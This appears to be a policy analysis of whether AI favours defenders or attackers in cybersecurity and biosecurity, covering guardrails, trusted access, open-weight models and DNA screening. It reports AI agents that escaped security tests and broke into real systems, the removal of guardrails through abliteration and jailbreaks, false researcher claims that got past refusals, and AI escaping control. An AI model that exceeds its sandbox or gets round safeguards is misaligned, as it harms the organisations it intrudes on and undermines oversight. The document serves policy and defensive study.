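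Zhuo and colleagues' case against access controls also applies to their own agents. They warn that restricted models can leak, or that other people can copy or rebuild them. If so, a trained attack agent can spread too, and a criminal who gets one does not have to train it. Their plan also relies on test networks that keep agents in, but in July 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both got out of security tests and into real organisations' systems. Better auditing would help, but a mistake would do more harm with a more capable agent.

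It is also unclear whether an agent can be "defensive-only" if it has learned to recognise the flaws that attackers use. It could refuse to write exploits and still tell a criminal where the flaws are. The idea works better if the attack agent's findings become a patch or a rule that blocks a type of attack, because defenders can then share the patch or rule without releasing the agent.

Much of the paper's case has also become less urgent since February, because general models such as Mythos Preview can already find and exploit flaws. Defenders with access to one may not need a specialised attack agent. It makes sense for them to use that ability on their own systems, under tight control. The case for training new agents to be even better at attacking is weaker while most reported flaws remain unrepaired.

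### Getting rid of whole kinds of flaw

A patch usually removes one flaw, and the next search may find another. Formal verification, which protects seL4, uses proofs to rule out every flaw of a given kind, so it is about the most durable advantage defenders could get from AI.

A proof could rule out all of a program's memory errors at once, and the flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard suggest how much that would help. Of the roughly 95 flaws listed there in early November with an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about two thirds were memory errors. In these, a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, or uses memory it has already given up.

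The main obstacle to formally verifying software has been the amount of expert work it takes. The original proof for the seL4 operating-system core covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but it ran to about 200,000 lines and took experts years to write. If AI can write most of such proofs, verification could spread from a few small, critical programs to many more.

Newer programming languages achieve some of the same protection with little effort by automatically rejecting most memory errors. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing much of its new code in such languages. AI contributed little to that decline but could extend it by helping to rewrite the older code, although each rewrite can introduce other kinds of mistakes.

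The wolfSSL flaw let the library accept a forged certificate. A program can do that without misusing memory, so a proof of memory safety would have missed the flaw. Only a proof that the library rejects every forged certificate would have ruled it out.

Even a proof of the right general kind can leave out something important. Researchers had proved the security of part of WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, years before Mathy Vanhoef showed in 2017 how to attack it. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover what happens if an attacker tricks a device into installing the same encryption key twice. Proofs also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

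### Who is ahead at the end of 2026?

AI has probably helped defenders more than attackers where one organisation controls the code and can update its users quickly, as Mozilla does. It may well have helped attackers more where volunteer projects have long backlogs or organisations install patches late. Defenders there now know about many more flaws, but attackers can also find those flaws more easily. A joint report by three security organisations, covered by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who move faster than defenders can patch.

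There is little direct evidence that AI has helped defenders more than attackers. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two of them, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could also reflect successful defense, since a flaw that defenders find and fix before any attacker notices it counts as unexploited. The count also excludes flaws that attackers found with AI and that defenders still don't know about.

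Several missing measurements would help to settle the question:

- How long it takes from finding a flaw until most users have installed the repair. The dashboard stops at the release of a patch.
- How quickly attackers turn a published repair into a working exploit, and how much AI has shortened that time.
- How many of the flaws that AI finds for defenders attackers would also have found, since that decides how much each repair is worth.
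- How well AI attackers do against a network with a trained security team, and how much better that team does with AI of its own.
- Whether successful break-ins and the losses from them have risen or fallen among similar organisations with and without AI defences.

Developers could provide some of this. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak, which is similar to Anthropic's. If both companies counted installed repairs, people could compare them and see whether either was closing flaws faster than it reported them.

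## What happens when defenders cannot use the strongest models?

Anthropic and OpenAI give some of their strongest models only to defenders they have approved, through programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Other defenders can use a public version with guardrails, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse requests judged harmful. They can also download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Hugging Face tried both options in July 2026 while dealing with the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

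### The break-in from Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system gave the first warning of an intrusion. The company's security software produces alerts all day, most of which mean nothing. A language model sorts through them, and this time it found several that together revealed an intruder.

The team closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also had to use a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruder had done. Much of the log was misleading. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that the agents had repeated steps that had already worked and produced thousands of lines of made-up text. Some of their activity was also a decoy.

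Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. Analysing an attack requires giving the model the attacker's commands and code, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests that contained them. Hugging Face says these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents built on the model reconstructed the order of events and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, and says that no credentials or attack data left the company. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the same agents' transcripts too charitably, so it would be sensible for people to check this kind of analysis before relying on it.

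The response seems to have worked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn its agents were responsible until it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, give GLM-5.2 too much credit when they write that it helped to detect the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only for the analysis that followed detection, and doesn't name the model behind its alerts. The difference matters because guardrails would have done much more harm by delaying detection than by delaying the analysis.

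GLM-5.2 wasn't one of the strongest models either. Z.ai had released it less than four weeks before the attack, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Most of the attacking agents ran on a more capable model that OpenAI had never released. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to read the log, which is an easier job than finding unknown flaws.

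Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it "vetted and ready before an incident". It adds that this isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It also changed its alarms so a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place over a weekend, so slow alarms may also have slowed its response.

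### What the refusals show

The case shows that guardrails can delay a defender during an attack while the attacker faces none. Hugging Face hasn't said how long the refusals delayed it. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". The complaint is fair, because an intruder with working credentials can do a lot of damage in a day. But Help Net Security overstates the problem in writing that an effective defence would have been impossible with guardrailed models. Hugging Face's staff could have read the log themselves, though the company estimates that this would have taken days.

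The case does not show that guardrails do more harm than good. *When guardrails go wrong*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a closed model launched the attack, the guardrails on other closed models hindered the defence, and an open model helped the defenders. However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the attacking models' safeguards for the test, so the attack is poor evidence that guardrails don't stop attackers. OpenAI says in its incident report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, though this is a company's claim about its own product. Guardrails' successes are also much less visible than their failures, because criminals who give up after a model refuses to help them don't report it.

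To judge a guardrail, we would need to know how many attackers and defenders it blocks, and what the attackers do next. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people send a provider requests containing real attack code, and that 950 of them are defenders and 50 are attackers. A filter that blocks 20% of the defenders and 90% of the attackers stops 190 defenders and 45 attackers, so about four in five of the people it blocks are defenders. The filter could still be worthwhile if blocking an attacker prevents more than about four times as much harm as blocking a defender causes.

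But if 40 of those 45 attackers download an equally good open-weight model, the filter stops only five. Each of those five would then have to be 38 times as harmful. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for the Trump administration, made a cruder version of this point after the attack, when he said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He is partly right, because a guardrail protects people much less once a free model can do the same task. But a guardrail may still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run that model, and his argument doesn't apply to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do.

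The refusals came from ordinary commercial services. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme only afterwards, as part of a settlement between the two companies, so the case also doesn't show that approved access would have failed.

### Can a model tell who is asking?

One remedy is to make guardrails better at distinguishing defenders from attackers. Developers could train a model to consider what the user wants done as well as what the request contains. Hugging Face needed the model to explain what some commands had already done, not to write new ones. A provider could allow that kind of explanation and still refuse to build or improve an attack.

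This would probably remove many needless refusals, and providers should do it anyway. But an attacker can present his own failed attempt as a log from a break-in and ask why it didn't work, and an answer that helps a defender would often help him too.

A model also can't check what its users say about themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put more than 200 requests on terrorist topics to 134 models. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* reports that users who claimed to be safety researchers, without any proof, were almost nine times as likely to get an answer. The models answered 16.9% of these requests. The same trick can also work in computer security. Attackers will make such claims if models accept them, but a model that ignores them will refuse real researchers too. More training can't fully solve this problem because the proof has to come from outside the conversation.

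### Approved users

Under trusted access, a developer checks who a user is, gives them a model with fewer guardrails than the public version, monitors how they use it, and withdraws access if something looks wrong. Anthropic sells its Fable models with guardrails on cyber tasks and gives approved organisations access to its Mythos models. OpenAI has Daybreak and a model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI also limits the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for ordinary users.

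Giving approved defenders access to a more permissive model is the best of the remedies for planned work, such as searching a company's own software for flaws. It is less reliable in an emergency, because a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for someone to approve its application. It has to apply before anything goes wrong, and many organisations won't think to do that. The defender also has to send its logs, including any passwords in them, to another company. And an intruder who steals an approved account can use the permissive model until somebody notices.

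Governments can also cut off approved users. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that people had found a way around Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks. Blocking foreign access led to a worldwide suspension of Fable 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). A hospital that relied on Fable 5 for its defences would have lost access even if it had done nothing wrong.

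Z.ai tried a temporary form of trusted access with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. In August it announced that it would delay publishing the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, until Z.ai published the parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require for their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is long enough to test a model and warn some partners, but far too short to repair much software.

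### Open models for everyone

An open-weight model avoids the emergency problem. Defenders can download it in advance, adapt it to their own systems and use it on a Saturday night without asking anyone. Their data stays on their own machines, and no company or government can switch the model off. (A ban on new downloads would still hurt. Sherman points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model Hugging Face fell back on, though he grants that such models can contain hidden back doors.)

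GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lack of refusals made the model useful to Hugging Face and would make it just as useful to a criminal.

People can also quickly remove the guardrails on open models. Researchers found in 2024 that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses a request. People disable that part by altering the model's published parameters, a technique called abliteration. Enter.co reports that abliterated versions of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear in 2024 and now take less than three. One small model from Meta scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's test, while an abliterated version scored 3.

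Anthropic's researchers found much the same with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it, which is an advantage of open models.

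### The dispute after the attack

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, soon announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to give defenders open models "they can trust and control". It cited the Hugging Face case as proof that defenders are held back when they can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves. Members of the alliance and other companies then signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models too early. They argued that openness helps security in the long run and keeps the United States competitive. OpenAI signed too, although its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to those of the best models.

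Dario Amodei replied to the letter the same day. He agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, but rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more in some cases where they have a strong natural advantage. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a particular open model raises the risk.

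Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei seems right that the answer depends on the task. An open model that is good at reading the logs of past attacks is a clear gain, because that task mainly helps defenders. But the same model can also write attacks for flaws that hospitals can't quickly repair, which mainly helps attackers, and nobody can release the first ability without the second.

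His proposal for testing also has a gap. Testing reduces the risk only if a bad result leads the developer to hold the model back, or if someone else can make it do so. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 and found the results worrying enough to delay the release by two weeks, but then published it, and an American rule would not bind the company.

In November the news site Transformer reported on what people do with open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their guardrails removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that the site had only about 600 abliterated models in 2024. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days.

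These figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the models may be too weak to help with a serious attack, and one person or program can download the same model many times. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing guardrails, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's investigation shows that a defender can have good reasons to want a model without guardrails.

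Some of the models are harder to excuse. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, and in early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for "offensive cyber". The same maker's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3. So did a third party's version whose creators say they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and not the others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the guardrails themselves, but thinks mass distribution makes it needlessly easy. Removing models that people openly market for crime would take very little away from honest defenders.

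### How long a head start lasts

If open models eventually catch up, trusted access can only give defenders a head start. Several groups have measured how far behind the open models are:

| Who compared them | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, on 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, on the same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
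| CAISI, on overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, on building attacks | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI puts the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months when tests on simulated networks are included, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the gap in general capabilities at about four months. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how future models will compare.

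The gap for Mythos Preview matters most here because Anthropic held that model back to give defenders time. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters at the end of August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other leading open models never succeeded. Defenders therefore lost most of their lead over one company's model but kept their lead over the others for longer.

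Five months is enough time to repair one flaw. If a software company takes a month each to get access, search its code and check the results, and then two weeks to patch the flaw, which is Anthropic's average, users would have six weeks left to install the patch.

A five-month head start is much too short to clear the backlog of reported flaws in open-source software. Even if maintainers made all the repairs on Anthropic's dashboard after April, they fixed only about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws still open on 2 November, two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, would take about four years. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms, but about nine in ten would have to be for maintainers to finish in five months.

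Open models also make it cheaper to attack people who haven't installed a published patch. Anthropic's browser tests used known flaws, and a smaller version of GLM-5.3 could link several known flaws into one attack for about $20. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) predicted a rise in attacks on known flaws that people hadn't yet patched. Defenders with a head start should therefore shift some of that time from finding more flaws to getting existing patches installed.

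An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments rely less on guardrails and export bans, and prepare for a time when everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. Preparing is good advice, but it takes time, so delaying bad actors' access by even a few months is worthwhile if people use those months. The delay is worth very little to an organisation that can't get the restricted model and has nobody to install the fixes.

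### Who is left out

Trusted access suits large organisations. Although Anthropic has admitted more security teams since Glasswing began, a company still has to know about such a programme, apply to it and employ someone who can use the model. A firm with 20 staff may have nobody who works on security. It benefits if its software suppliers have access, but that doesn't help it fix its own badly configured server or respond to an attack in progress.

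Banks and hospitals depend on open-source software maintained by volunteers. Approved companies send these volunteers reports of flaws found by a model, but the volunteers may have to judge the reports without access to that model. Giving them access would help them check the reports and repair the flaws, but only if it came with money or staff, because someone still has to read the results. The model's developer would also need a way to approve individuals, which is harder than approving a company with an office and a legal department.

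Defenders outside the United States can also lose access because of a US government decision. This can happen to a hospital in Kenya even if it passes all of a provider's checks. Attackers in the same country are unlikely to have relied on approved access, so the cut-off mainly hurts defenders.

Open models are available to more of these people, but running them still costs money. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much as comparable closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and it became available to everyone on the same day. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and running it at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether defenders without a large server were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of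 Nvidia's small desktop AI machines. If so, a mid-sized company could follow Hugging Face's advice, but a village clinic could not.

Small organisations could share an open model run by a national emergency-response team or a hospital association, which would test it, maintain it and use it to analyse logs for any member under attack. The team or association could also hold approved access to a stronger closed model for jobs the open one can't do. Members would have to trust it with sensitive records, and a fault in the shared model would affect all of them. Sharing is probably still the better option for a clinic that has no security staff, can't run an open model itself and never applied for access to a closed one.

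## Can AI defend against engineered pandemics?

A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Someone has to design and test a vaccine, then make and give billions of doses, and a virus released in one city can reach every continent in the meantime. AI could speed up some of these steps, but several of the most useful defences against a pandemic hardly need it.

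### Why attackers have the advantage

The most detailed analysis is a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five differences they found between attack and defence:

- Pathogens multiply by themselves, while vaccines and drugs need approval, factories and distribution.
- Making one dangerous pathogen costs far less than protecting whole populations from it.
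- An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or alter one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, while a single failure of defence could be a global catastrophe.
- Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they can work openly.

Only the last of these favours the defender, and it may weaken as biotechnology gets cheaper. Bengio and colleagues also report that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but they cite the same RAND study, so this is not a separate finding.

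The direction is probably right, but a count of four against one doesn't show how large the advantage is. The point about 1,500 pathogens also applies much more to vaccines than to masks, since a good mask filters different airborne viruses about equally well. And prevention can fail without a catastrophe, for example if a release infects 50 people before health workers contain it.

Dario Amodei accepts that attack and defence are unequal in biology but thinks it "conceivable" that technology could shift the balance towards defence, according to the forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*.

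### How much AI has helped attackers so far

AI models do very well on written tests of virology. In one test that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It is far less clear how much such a model helps an amateur do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far on this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus.

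Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

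The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that AI gives them no help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Some of its members might have finished with more time.

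Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used AI most did no better than the rest. One explanation is that a novice can't tell when a model's answer is wrong, which would be less of a problem for a trained biologist. The trial didn't test trained biologists, or the stronger models that companies have released since. But it supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

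The precautions developers took in 2025 are more worrying. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence of a dangerous capability.

The heads of all three companies were still worried in June 2026, when they signed an open letter about DNA screening. The letter warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. In August a new RAND plan's lead author said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

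These warnings are compatible with the trial's results, because a company has to consider whether its model might seriously help anyone, including a skilled person, while the trial measured the average benefit to novices. In the general risk test, the increase in attacks due to AI therefore looks modest for novices using 2025 models and is largely unknown for experts using current ones.

### Screening orders for DNA

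Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA instead of making it, so suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, which doesn't require advanced AI. A supplier compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, staff look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

But AI makes the comparison less reliable. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer looks like a known threat. Screeners can respond by using a biological model of their own, which can be a narrow one, to predict what a sequence does. The US screening standard was due to move from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*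 that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance less than two weeks before that date.

The White House published a new DNA screening policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified. The agency will attack the software to find its weaknesses. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

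This is an improvement on asking suppliers to vouch for themselves. But the policy doesn't apply to privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only those buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack complains that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order. Even if 95% of suppliers screen their orders, they may stop far fewer than 95% of attackers, because attackers can choose where to buy.

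Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole US market, which the signatories of the June letter also wanted. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers would then adopt the same checks to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That seems plausible for companies, but a government with its own laboratories would be unaffected.

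Screening an order is quick, and the delays are mostly political. The November policy came 15 months after its deadline and won't take full effect until October 2027.

### Finding an outbreak early

If someone does release a pathogen, the next chance to stop it is to notice the outbreak while it is small. Laboratories can sequence genetic material from patients or sewage and look for anything unfamiliar or spreading quickly. Early warning matters because 100 infections become 6,400 in a month if cases double every five days, and health workers can trace the contacts of 100 people much more easily.

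AI will probably help most by sorting the test results. Suppose a country tests 10,000 samples a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff then have ten false alarms a day to investigate, and will soon stop taking alarms seriously. A model that wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand would leave them with one. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and decisions during a crisis, but warn that it could also enable more sophisticated weapons.

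AI may also help investigators tell whether a pathogen was engineered and trace it to a region or even a laboratory. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, regards this as one of the few biological uses of AI that clearly favour defence. (He contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two sources aren't fully independent.) He argues that attackers will be more cautious if they expect to be identified, and that such tools give them no advantage. The second claim is a little too strong, since attackers can study any published detector, but the tools do seem much safer than ones that design pathogens. Deterrence will work better on governments than on people who don't care about being caught.

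There is little evidence that AI already finds outbreaks earlier. AI can't find a pathogen in a sample that nobody collected, and many places do little sampling. An alarm also achieves nothing until officials act on it, which may mean closing airports or schools before they are certain the threat is real.

### Designing vaccines and drugs

Designing a vaccine may account for little of the time it takes to make one available, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days.

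That case is unusually favourable, because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which part of the virus to target. Scientists have looked for an HIV vaccine for about four decades without success. If an attacker released a pathogen that was equally hard to vaccinate against, designing the vaccine could be the main obstacle, and AI might make the difference between having one and having none.

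AI systems can now propose new proteins, including ones that might block an infection. Bengio and colleagues note that many of these designs don't work, so researchers still have to test them in a laboratory. Even so, generating candidates with AI can be faster than designing each one by hand, and AI agents can automate parts of the design and testing cycle. Research groups have also built agents that review the literature, suggest hypotheses and plan experiments.

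Moulange calls better protein design "defence-neutral" because it helps attackers about as much as defenders. He argues that such tools aren't enough in a field where attackers already have the advantage. This is a good reason not to count every tool that might help with vaccines as a defence. But it doesn't show that the tools do net harm, because most people with the skill and equipment to use them are trying to cure diseases.

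AI can do much less about the later steps. Researchers have to give a vaccine to thousands of volunteers, then wait for immune responses and any side effects. Faster regulatory review would help, as Turner suggests, and so would spare factory capacity. Money also affects which vaccines get developed. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely dropped it for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

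AI may therefore be most useful before an attack. Researchers could use it to look for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, then test the drugs' safety and stockpile the best ones. This slow work would be finished before the outbreak, and doctors would only have to check that a drug works against the new virus.

### Masks and clean air

Physical protection, such as well-fitting masks, filters and better ventilation in buildings, stops people from breathing in a pathogen. Defenders don't have to know which virus they face, so they can use these measures from the first day. Bengio and colleagues list cutting indoor transmission as one way to reduce biological risk whether or not AI is involved.

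Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. If masks stop half of infections, and cleaner air stops 40% of those that remain, it falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. No vaccine is needed to reach that point. But if only half as many infections are prevented by masks because people often take them off, the number is 3 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 1.35, and the outbreak keeps growing. (These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the disease and the building.)

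AI adds very little here. It might help engineers decide which buildings to improve first, but someone still has to buy the masks and install the filters. Factories can't suddenly make enough masks for everyone, and installing filters in a country's schools and hospitals takes years, so most of the work has to be done before an outbreak.

RAND (2025) studied physical defences against very severe biological threats, including a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment. A few weeks of masks would not be enough against such a pathogen. RAND wanted the United States to find practical ways to keep critical functions going. The people who run water and power supplies would presumably need protection first.

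RAND's 2026 plan, which Axios describes, adds that preparation can deter an attack. Someone who expects an outbreak to die out has less reason to start one. This argument also applies to vaccines, but masks and clean air can be in place before anyone knows which pathogen to expect.

### Which defences need powerful biological AI?

| Defence | Need for powerful biological AI | Main limit on speed |
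|---|---|---|
| Comparing DNA orders with known threats | None | Laws that cover every supplier |
| Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does | High, though a narrow model may be enough | Standards and testing |
| Sequencing samples to find outbreaks | Low for finding them, higher for tracing their origin | Sampling and decisions to act |
| Designing vaccines and drugs | Low for familiar viruses, possibly high for difficult ones | Trials, factories and delivery |
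| Masks and filtered air | None | Stockpiles, building work and people's cooperation |

The claim that nothing else would protect us as well as advanced AI is weaker in biology than in software. A country that gave up the most powerful biological models would lose some protection against unfamiliar sequences and might wait longer for a difficult vaccine, but it could still screen DNA orders against known threats, monitor sewage, stockpile masks and clean the air in its hospitals.

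Masks only slow an outbreak, and people won't wear them forever, which is a good reason to keep some AI for vaccines and drugs. But slowing an outbreak gives people time to develop those vaccines. It would be a mistake to spend so much effort on AI that nobody buys the masks.

### Keeping the benefit while limiting the spread

One way to keep AI's help is to build specialised models. A model that predicts how antibodies bind to a virus can't guide a novice through laboratory work or break into a network. But specialised models can still be misused. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those high-risk tools, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the best-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

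Developers can also leave data about dangerous pathogens out of training, which seems to work better than teaching a finished model to refuse. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples can be ten times as effective as later defences at preventing people from retraining an open-weight model for harm. But it may also make the model worse at useful work such as designing antiviral drugs, which requires knowledge of viruses. As a compromise, developers could publish a version trained without the sensitive data and keep the full version for approved laboratories. This would work only if outsiders couldn't add the data back, which is presumably why RAND's plan would protect datasets as well as tools.

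*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends several of these measures together, including removing dangerous information, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, and having DNA suppliers check records of how a customer used such a tool before making the DNA. Checking these records is attractive because the supplier could see how the customer arrived at a sequence, but it would mean asking companies to reveal valuable research, so they would need strong guarantees of confidentiality.

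Trusted access probably suits biology better than computer security. Millions of organisations have software to repair, but relatively few design vaccines or trace pathogens, and most of those are established institutions that a developer can check. Clinics can use a vaccine without access to the model that designed it. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers, and OpenAI has started a programme for defenders called Rosalind Biodefense.

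Moulange complained in 2025 that many people who work on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. He wants developers to give defenders early versions of their tools, learn what defenders need and then measure whether the tools help. He also suggests running randomised trials with professional biological defenders, similar to those already run with novices. Such a trial could show whether AI helps a vaccine team reach a working candidate sooner, and whether the vaccine would still be ready sooner after testing and manufacturing.

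## Could defensive AI stop an AI that has escaped human control?

A misaligned AI might run on machines its developer can't reach and be as capable as any AI people could use against it. The agent incidents of 2026 fell well short of this, so the debate relies mostly on arguments, analogies and invented scenarios. In Drexler's prepared world, a long head start helps defenders avoid the difficulty of facing such an AI, but real defenders may not have one.

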